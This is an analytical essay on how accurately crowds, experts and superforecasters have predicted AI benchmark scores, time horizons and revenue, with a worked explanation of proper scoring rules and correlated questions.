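These were the median forecasts and the results at the first deadline.

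| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best published score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. If the intervals had been accurate and the four benchmarks independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so one unexpected improvement in those models could have caused both misses.

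Robustness was the only benchmark on which the crowd overestimated progress. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that AI was quickly becoming more capable while its safety properties lagged behind. The evidence for this is thin, since the shortfall was under four points on a single test and the crowd had given such a result a reasonable probability.

The crowd's forecasts for later MATH deadlines were also far too low, so the error in the table wasn't just bad luck, even though Google published the record on the day of the deadline. In 2021 the crowd forecast 21% for June 2023, and the result was 69.6%. It forecast 52% for 2025, and Barnett's similar question about MATH resolved at 94.8%. The forecasts were therefore too low by about 38 points after nine months, 49 points after less than two years, and 43 points at the longest horizon. On MATH, the forecast with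 the shortest horizon was nearly as far off as the others, though one benchmark can't establish how accuracy depends on horizon.

Both contests support the same conclusion about benchmarks, but they aren't independent evidence for it. Forecasters in both made these predictions between December 2020 and September 2021, and both sets of results include the same sudden gains by language models.

### Excuses for the forecasters

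Steinhardt considered whether the Hypermind forecasters had simply done a bad job. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per deadline, which isn't much for careful work. The interface also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. One participant wrote in a comment on *AI forecasting two years in* that this had "massively constrained some predictions". The participant also suspected that Hypermind's display of the current scores had led uninformed forecasters to predict lower scores.

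The interface's limit on width could reasonably explain the miss on MMLU, but probably not the one on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked on AI Digest's survey, had published his own predictions for the contest. He thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result without the limit. On MATH, he hadn't used all the width the interface allowed. A more flexible interface would probably have led him to give more weight to high scores, but he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

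Steinhardt also had a forecast that avoided most of these problems. He had paid Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, around $2,500 to predict the best score on MATH in 2026. The group had won the first two seasons of INFER, a forecasting platform, according to *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*. Samotsvety used software that accepted a distribution of any shape, but still put about three quarters of its probability below 50.3%, a score that Google reached four years early.

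Samotsvety was forecasting 2026 and had left about a quarter of its probability for higher scores, so this wasn't a direct miss. But a best published score can't go down, and 94.8% was already on record, so the answer for 2026 must be in that top quarter, and probably far into it. Samotsvety underestimated the score despite better pay, a good record and a free choice of distribution.

Steinhardt believed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd. That may be true, but nobody had recorded researchers' predictions in advance, and he later explained that he had been thinking of hallway conversations.

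Hypermind's forecasters guessed too low again for the next deadline, although they had seen the first results. In July 2022, their median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt, who was also registering forecasts, said at the time that this seemed too low because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. The actual score was 86.4%, far outside the distribution they had settled on by August. The MATH result fell within their range.

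In 2021 few teams had tried MATH and all the scores were very low, so forecasters had hardly any trend to extend. A reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested that they could have done better by looking at how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks just after their release. On one of them, a language test called LAMBADA, the record went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader thought, admittedly with hindsight, that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance. Such a forecast would have needed a low median and a long upper tail, which was hard to enter on Hypermind.

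## Panels and yearly surveys since 2022

Steinhardt guessed that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the Hypermind crowd. Testing this requires asking specialists and experienced generalist forecasters the same questions and recording both groups' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in a 2022 tournament, and it has also run a monthly panel since June 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends tracking the accuracy of different types of forecaster in this way, on questions that resolve soon. AI Digest's yearly surveys, by contrast, are open to anyone.

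All of these projects include questions about test scores in the near future and about AGI or something close to it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast on 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions would resolve within two or three years, while others covered risks up to 2100.

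About half of the participants were specialists in one of these subjects. The rest were *superforecasters*, generalists whose forecasts on earlier questions had scored well for accuracy. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, use the word mostly for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the institute has also published the figures as 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison because the groups are so close in size.

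The institute wanted to know whether people who disagree about catastrophic risks can persuade each other. Participants deliberated in four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had moved the other much after four months. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to get embarrassing feedback soon.

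By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 short-term questions had resolved, providing some feedback on the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test with long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students.

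| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the actual result a higher probability in every row. This counts against Steinhardt's guess but doesn't refute it, because specialists who spend four months in a tournament about human extinction may not be typical machine-learning researchers. The experts' figures weren't good either. A forecaster who held all four of their probabilities could have given at most an 8.6% chance to the four results together, even if all four had the same cause.

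Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, four months after Minerva set its record on MATH. At least for MATH, they therefore had a weaker excuse than the Hypermind crowd of 2021, who could say there was no trend to extend.

The average somewhat exaggerates the error because it includes the Olympiad question, which was about the year an AI system would win gold. If no system had won gold by 2025, the question would still be open and would not have entered the average. Without it, the averages are about 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, which is still low.

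Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Results on climate technology help to explain why the experts' lead on AI didn't give them a lead overall. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Specialists in both fields expected more of their own technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

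Both groups looked weakest when compared with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule, though they did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median forecast beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

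As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, these rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change on MATH would have been badly wrong. The comparison covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that extending a trend line would have beaten people on AI benchmarks specifically. The institute also found no link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-run risk.

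The next group of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question avoids having to define AGI but depends on one person's opinion.

### A monthly panel of experts

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), had surveyed its members three times before the first results came out in November 2025. It had 339 experts at that point: 119 from policy organisations, 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

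Murphy and colleagues chose experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel's members are prominent but do not necessarily have a record as forecasters. Each month they receive a survey on a theme such as scientific research or jobs, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three. For most quantities they give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, so the surveys measure both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. Uncertainty and disagreement contributed about equally to the spread of forecasts.

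These are some of the questions that the panel has answered.

| Question | Date or dates | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of very large data centres worldwide | 2026, 2027 and 2030 | A measurement |
| Longest METR time horizon at 80% success | End of 2026 | A measurement |
| Share of US electricity used by AI | 2027, 2030 and 2040 | A measurement |
| Share of new hires at 15 big technology companies with up to a year's experience | 2026, 2030 and 2040 | A measurement |
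| Share of the panel's experts who consider a given cognitive limitation of AI serious | End of 2030 | A vote of the panel |
| Whether most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Before 2100 | A vote of the panel |

Short-term and long-term questions often differ only in their dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asks panelists to forecast AI's share of electricity consumption "in the years 2027, 2030 and 2040". Their answers will eventually allow a comparison of short-term and long-term accuracy that Prieto couldn't make with the Metaculus tournament, where the two kinds of question were about different subjects. If the panel's errors on electricity are much larger for 2030 than for 2027, the longer horizon is a plausible reason. That comparison won't be possible before about 2031.

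Because the panel keeps its members, the institute can also repeat a long-range question and see who has changed their forecast. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Nobody can score these forecasts for another fourteen years, so it isn't yet possible to tell whether the changes made them more accurate.

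### Questions settled by a vote

The panel's AGI question concerns a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. No benchmark measures all this, so the question is whether more than half of the panelists will agree that such a system exists.

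In April and May 2026, the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert's central estimate is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before about 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. The median superforecaster also said 80%, and gave a central estimate of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it is not a forecast that AGI is as likely as not by 2050. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and wouldn't reach even odds until some time between 2050 and 2065.

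When a panel's vote decides the outcome of a question, the question writer doesn't have to specify every detail, but forecasters have to predict their colleagues' opinions, which may change with fashion or with the panel's membership. The numbers are also easy to misread. On a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, the institute first reported predicted shares of the vote as if they were probabilities, and corrected the wording after readers objected.

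### The panel's benchmark forecasts

In its first surveys, the panel's median expert expected AI systems to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Murphy and colleagues define saturation, the point at which a test stops separating the best systems, as a score of 90%. Of the experts, 23% had a median forecast at least that high. By the end of 2025, the record was already 40.7%. A forecast for 2026 proved wrong sooner. A model soon scored 33% on hard problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, which the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

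In the spring 2026 survey, the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which measures task length in human working time, not how far ahead a forecast looks. METR gives each model software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The 80% horizon is shorter because models succeed more often on short tasks.

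When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, so all three groups expected the record to at least double in about eight months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

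That was already above the public's median forecast, and 18 minutes short of the experts' and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters', with more than seven months left. Unless METR revises the measurement downwards, those last two forecasts can turn out too high only if progress nearly stops for the rest of the year.

The panel also forecast when a model would first reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Together with the forecasts for 2026, these dates imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December takes about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours also takes about 1.2 doublings, but under the experts' median forecast, it would take between three and four years, or between 2.5 and 3.25 years per doubling.

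The two medians can come from different people, so perhaps no single expert believes in this slowdown. Some panelists may also expect METR to run out of tasks, or generally distrust extending exponential trends. Still, the long-term forecast looks hard to reconcile with the short-term one, which was nearly out of date before the survey closed. The superforecasters' short-term and long-term answers are more consistent, with a doubling every 10 to 20 months after 2026.

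### A dispute over ForecastBench

The panel's fifth survey asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a benchmark the institute also runs. ForecastBench measures how accurately AI systems predict events and compares them with a group of superforecasters who answered questions in 2024. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public.

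In a February 2026 blog post, the institute described superforecasters as "the most bullish group" on this question. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the post left out the reasons the superforecasters had given.

Many who expected an early win for AI thought it wouldn't mean much. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or share prices, where a machine benefits from plenty of data. The benchmark also tests several systems every two weeks, so one might eventually pass the human score by luck.

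These are good reasons not to treat 2028 as the date when machines will forecast better than people. They don't make the forecast wrong, because the question was about the benchmark, and a flaw that helps machines win is a good reason to predict that they will win soon. The institute's post said in the same passage that people disagreed about the milestone's significance. Good Judgment quotes that remark and then objects to the lack of detail. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but this doesn't affect the argument about frozen baselines.

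Another objection to the word "bullish" is that the superforecasters, though the most optimistic of the three groups about AI, gave a median date more than a year later than an earlier trend projection. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had extended a straight line through the AI systems' scores. The best system had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, and scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. The line reached the superforecasters' score in late 2026, with a 95% interval that ended in January 2028.

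### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest's respondents were very different from the institute's panel. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part in the survey for 2025, and that most had come through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected "High-Level Machine Intelligence" by 2030, which was very soon by the standards of the institute's panel. The survey defined the term as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

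On the five benchmarks, their median forecasts were mostly close.

| Benchmark | Record at the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
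| FrontierMath | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

Where there are two records, the second includes o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The OSWorld result is the corrected one, but the coverage of its intervals may not reflect the correction.

Forecasters missed in both directions, whereas on MATH and MMLU their forecasts had been far too low. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, almost 13 too low on OSWorld, and about 7 too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some of those who overshot on SWE-bench Verified had argued that scores climb quickly once they enter the steep middle part of an S-shaped curve, and that laboratories work especially hard on this benchmark. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and isn't sure why the score didn't get closer to 90%. The models it has tested have together solved 87% of the problems, more than any single model had.

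Respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Across all five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges did. This is weak evidence of good calibration because there were only five outcomes. If everyone had given the same range for Cybench, coverage for that benchmark would have been either 0% or 100%, and adding respondents would not have made it more informative. Fewer than half of those who answered each question gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

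Some forecasters seem not to have read the background material, because they predicted a score above 1.82 on RE-Bench. RE-Bench gives a maximum score for each of its seven tasks, and those maximums average 1.82.

### Before and after o3

The FrontierMath forecast looks the most impressive, with a median of 40% against a result of 40.7%, but that median combines two groups of forecasts that erred in opposite directions. Epoch AI puts the median before o3 about 30% below the result and the median after it about 10% above, without specifying whether these are percentages of the score or percentage points.

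According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their predictions before o3 was announced and 275 made them after. A different ratio would have changed the pooled median, even if each person's beliefs had stayed the same. If the survey had closed before the announcement, it would have been another large underestimate.

The announcement of o3 also changed the question forecasters faced. Before it, they had to judge whether AI would make substantial progress within about a year on a benchmark where it scored 2%. Afterwards, they had to estimate how much further a score of about a quarter would rise. Epoch AI's reviewer admits he overreacted in the same way. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50%, and he now thinks he gave too much weight to o3's sudden jump.

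The announcement also made it harder to compare the skill of earlier and later respondents on SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest updated the reference scores several weeks after opening the survey, and some people who predicted slower progress had started from the old record of 55%.

### The revenue miss

The survey also included questions about developments outside the benchmarks, and respondents made their largest error among these on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenues of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained that figure, the worst coverage in the survey.

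Epoch AI considers several possible explanations for the inaccurate forecasts. Respondents may have confused annualised revenue, which projects the current rate over a full year, with the amount the companies would actually take in during 2025. However, of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full-year total, and 22 were too vague to classify. The survey had also provided annualised figures as a starting point, so anyone who simply multiplied them would have forecast annualised revenue.

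The survey gave respondents an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Combined revenue at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline. Applying the same multiple to the newer figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, so the old baseline could account for around two fifths of the miss. Epoch AI's own estimate attributes less of the miss to the baseline. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas actual revenue grew nearly fivefold.

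The respondents, however, overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's own risk rating would increase for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and just 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings increased.

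The group expected AI to overtake human workers within a few years, yet it underestimated how much money AI would make in the next year. It also overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern, so its forecasts were not too cautious across the board. Epoch AI suggests that people had less good data to extrapolate from on real-world effects than on benchmark scores.

### What changed in the 2026 survey

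AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had helped review the first one. Respondents had until 25 January to predict benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (how much more people can do with AI's help). They could skip any question.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was responsible for resolving the 2025 questions and choosing the scoring method, so he kept his name off the public ranking. Three of his colleagues finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Their weakest forecasts were for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than there was.

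The 2026 survey's questions about the Epoch Capabilities Index and the doubling time of METR's time horizon don't depend on a score from a single test, so they are less likely to become uninteresting when models score near the maximum on one. The forecasts are also harder to check by eye, because a doubling time depends on the resolver's choice of models and method of fitting the trend line.

The year-end questions are not due until 31 December, but METR's may already be hard to resolve, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest 50% horizon was about five hours at the start of the year, and even at the 2019 to 2025 pace it would have passed that limit and reached a little under 20 hours by December.

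Traders on Manifold expected faster growth than that. In one copy of the market that mirrors the survey's question, they gave a 53% chance that the doubling time would be less than four months and a 5% chance that it would be more than seven. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven months.

One METR researcher had forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours. About a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the same researcher called these forecasts for software "much too conservative". If that is right, the resolver may have to work out a doubling time from models that METR can't measure precisely. The question for the institute's panel is further from the limit of what METR can measure precisely,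 because it uses the 80% horizon, which was only about three hours in May.

### What happened to the long questions

Metaculus has gained many short-term benchmark questions since 2022, but some of them drew few forecasters. Its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* reproduces AI Digest's 13 questions. In one copy of the page, the ten questions displayed each had three to five forecasters. A median from so few people can move a lot when one of them changes their mind, and the forecast for SWE-bench Verified had moved 12 points in the past week.

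The user who moderates that survey had tried something similar a year earlier with *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024), a question with a nine-month horizon. Eight people answered it, and Metaculus annulled it. Short benchmark questions can attract many more forecasters, as the ARC-AGI-2 question did with 755.

Some of the new benchmark questions stay open for many years. Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* (2025), which concerns a Google model about the same scale as Gemini 2.5 Pro, opened in June 2025 and closes in January 2041. It had one forecaster, whose median date was July 2029.

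Forecasters still answer questions about AGI dates. The general-AI question from 2020 has continued to gain forecasters, and the new projects have added similar questions. The institute's panel forecast the date of AGI and METR's time horizon in the same survey. AI Digest's 2025 survey included a question about the date of human-level machine intelligence, which is also in the Metaculus copy, with a median in January 2033.

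Long-term questions probably make up a smaller share of new questions than they used to, but confirming this would take a full count of Metaculus' AI questions by opening date and deadline. The result would depend heavily on the counting method, because a benchmark question expires and someone has to write another for the next year, while a single AGI question can stay open for decades. Counting every question ever opened therefore favours short-term questions, while counting those open on a given day favours long-term ones. Of the ten questions shown in the Metaculus copy of the 2025 survey, eight had a deadline of 31 December 2025. The two with later deadlines were about when human-level machine intelligence will arrive and whether it will be bad for humanity.

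## What frequent scoring teaches forecasters

Sempere complained that people can't learn from questions that take fifteen years to resolve. With yearly benchmark questions, a forecaster predicts a benchmark result, sees the outcome within months and receives a score for the forecast. What forecasters can learn from the score depends on how the organisers calculate it and how many separate results it includes.

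### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The most obvious rule for yes/no questions rewards forecasters for claiming certainty they don't have. It awards the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so an 80% forecast that comes true scores 0.8. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average, but one who says 5% scores 0.80. Saying 0% would score 0.83.

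Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if forecasters can never expect to do better than by stating what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. The Brier score passes this test. For one yes/no question it is

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability of "yes" and *y* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower is better. If the forecaster's real belief is *q*, the expected score is

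*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *p* = *q*. Exaggerating in either direction worsens the expected score by the square of the exaggeration.

Benchmark questions usually ask for a distribution over possible test scores. The log score for such a forecast is ln *f*(*x*), where *f* is the forecaster's probability density and *x* is the result. A higher log score is better under this convention, though most recent work reverses the sign, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

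Suppose a forecaster believes *g* but reports *f*. The expected gain from doing so is the average of ln(*f*/*g*), weighted by *g*. Since ln *u* is never more than *u* − 1, this average is at most

∫ *g*(*f*/*g* − 1) d*x* = ∫ *f* d*x* − ∫ *g* d*x* = 1 − 1 = 0.

The forecaster therefore can't gain by misreporting, and breaks even only if *f* and *g* are the same.

The log score heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out to be wrong. On a yes/no question, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if not. Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences. For numerical questions, it adds a small, uniform amount of probability to everyone's distribution so that a single surprise can't produce a score of minus infinity.

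### Two forecasts of MMLU

In the Hypermind contest, the median forecast for MMLU in June 2022 was 57.1%. The result was 67.5%, which Steinhardt rounds to 68% in *AI forecasting one year in*. Imagine two forecasters who both submitted a normal distribution centred on 57.1, one with a standard deviation of 5 points and the other with 12. The log score of a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* is

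ln *f*(*x*) = −½ ln(2π) − ln *σ* − (*x* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²).

With a result of 68, the narrow forecast scores −0.92 − 1.61 − 2.38, or about −4.9. The wide one scores −0.92 − 2.48 − 0.41, or about −3.8. The wide forecast scores higher because it assigned about three times as much probability density to the result, although the two medians were equally wrong.

The middle term also penalizes wide forecasts. A forecast with a standard deviation of 30 would have scored −4.4. If the result had been exactly 57.1, the narrow forecast would have beaten the wide one by 0.9.

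The log score depends only on the forecast's density at the actual result, so it gives no credit for probability placed on nearby values. Gneiting and Raftery discuss an alternative, the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the result be at most *y*?" Using the convention that lower is better, the narrow forecast scores 8.1 benchmark points and the wide one 6.5, so the wide forecast wins under both rules.

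One result is poor evidence about which forecaster judged the uncertainty better. The wide forecast wins whenever the result is more than 7.3 points from 57.1. If a standard deviation of 12 is right, this happens only 54% of the time, so the overconfident forecaster wins almost half the time. If 5 is right, the wide forecast still wins about one time in seven. Averaging over many independent questions would separate the two. The narrow forecaster would score 1.5 lower per question on average if 12 were right, and the wide one would score about 0.5 lower if 5 were right.

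### Five benchmarks can count as fewer than two

Results on different benchmark questions are seldom independent. For instance, the June 2023 records on MMLU and MATH were both set with GPT-4. A forecaster who underestimated the model was likely to guess too low on both, and treating those as two separate errors would count the same mistake twice.

Suppose there are *n* results with equal variance, each measured as a distance from the forecast, and every pair has correlation *r*. Their average is as uncertain as the average of

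*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent results. Five questions with *r* = 0.5 count as about 1.7. Adding more benchmarks barely helps, because twenty would count as 1.9 and no number of them could count as more than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and a few years of results are too little to estimate the real correlation well. If it were 0.2, five questions would count as 2.8.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly.

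This makes yearly feedback slower than it looks. If a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the answer only 60% of the time, it takes roughly 16 independent results for that gap to equal two standard errors. At 1.7 a year, that is nearly ten years, even if each year is independent of the last. An organiser who wants forecasters to learn faster should probably add a question about revenue or public opinion before adding a sixth benchmark.

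Correlation between questions can also distort the incentives in a tournament. Since March 2024, Metaculus has compared each forecaster with the others on every question, added up the results and divided the prize money in proportion to the square of each positive total. It calls this "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. But squaring rewards gambles. A certain total of 100 counts as 10,000, while an even chance of 0 or 180 gives an average total of only 90 but counts as 16,200 on average. Bold bets mostly cancel out over many unrelated questions, but in a tournament about AI benchmarks, a forecaster can bet on fast progress everywhere and win or lose nearly all the bets together. Metaculus typically gives highly correlated questions less weight, which should limit this problem, though someone first has to judge which questions those are.

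### Steinhardt checks his reasons

After the Hypermind crowd's misses in 2022, Steinhardt urged machine-learning researchers to register forecasts for the following year. That July he published his own, with his reasons, in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. The forecasts came out of a one-hour meeting in which his research group listed considerations, looked up facts, made initial forecasts, then debated and revised them.

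For MATH, he estimated future progress in several ways. The record had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken it to 85.1% by June 2023. On other benchmarks, progress had often slowed after large early gains, so he guessed that the record would rise at 60% of that pace and reach 71%. He also added up the gains from possible improvements to Minerva, the record holder, and got 71% again. He put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%, based on how often laboratories had published leading language models and work on mathematics.

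He then noted that he had underestimated progress before and should perhaps go higher. The Metaculus median was 74%, and he raised his own from 71% to 73%. His median for MMLU was 82%.

The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the forecaster's 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result of 86.4% fell at his 66th percentile. Both results were well within the range he expected, though his last adjustment to the MATH forecast had moved it slightly further from the actual result.

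In his review a year later, Steinhardt also went back through the reasons. The table shows his estimates for MATH, in percentage points.

| Possible source of improvement | Estimate in July 2022 | Assessment in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than majority vote to choose among many attempts | 8, possibly up to 25 | About 10, but ineligible |
| Fine-tuning on more mathematical text | About 5 | −1, because the new system used less |
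| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4, if anyone paid for it | 4 |
| A larger model | A couple | 5 |
| More general training data | Not listed | 2 |

The assessments are also guesses. The ones that count toward the accepted score add up to 18 points, while the record rose by 19.3. His estimate for step-by-step reasoning relied partly on another paper, in which a similar technique raised accuracy on an easier mathematics test from 74% to 82%. The team that set the new MATH record had used the technique only to make its model's solutions easier to read.

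He learned more from listing his errors than from the result's position at the 41st percentile, which suggests that little was wrong. He had expected extra mathematical text to improve performance, which it didn't, and had forgotten that new models train on more data of every kind. These errors partly cancelled. The rules he drew from them were more specific than guessing higher next time. A new model can be worse than the old one in one respect, data can improve as well as model size, and laboratories may use tricks they don't report.

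Steinhardt was scoring his own forecasts and would also settle any ambiguity in the MATH question, an arrangement he called "a bit sketchy". He doesn't seem to have benefited from it. Counting the ineligible result would have put the answer near 80%, still below his 80th percentile forecast of 84%.

### Cotra corrects herself twice

Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, also answered AI Digest's survey for 2025. She did so on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. When she checked her answers a year later, her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high on nearly everything except FrontierMath. She had forecast revenue of about $17 billion for the three AI companies, far below the actual figure of about $30 billion. She noted that the conventional wisdom is that people make the opposite mistakes.

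Scoring showed one forecaster that her revenue forecast was wrong, but working out why was harder. She had misread the question as asking for the companies' total revenue in 2025, which did turn out to be close to her forecast of $17 billion. But she later realised that she must have multiplied the survey's outdated baseline by 3.8, in which case the misreading made no difference. Multiplying the newer figure instead would have given about $24 billion, so the old baseline could explain about half of her miss.

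In January 2026 she forecast $110 billion for the end of that year. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, her best guess for the growth in 2025, but it is only 3.6 times the December 2025 figure. If she meant the dollar amount, her new forecast has almost the same growth rate as the one that had just failed, but from a larger baseline.

Cotra's time-horizon forecast started from the trend since 2019, which pointed to a little less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster, and put her 80th percentile at around 40. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the previous record holder. By early March, she guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

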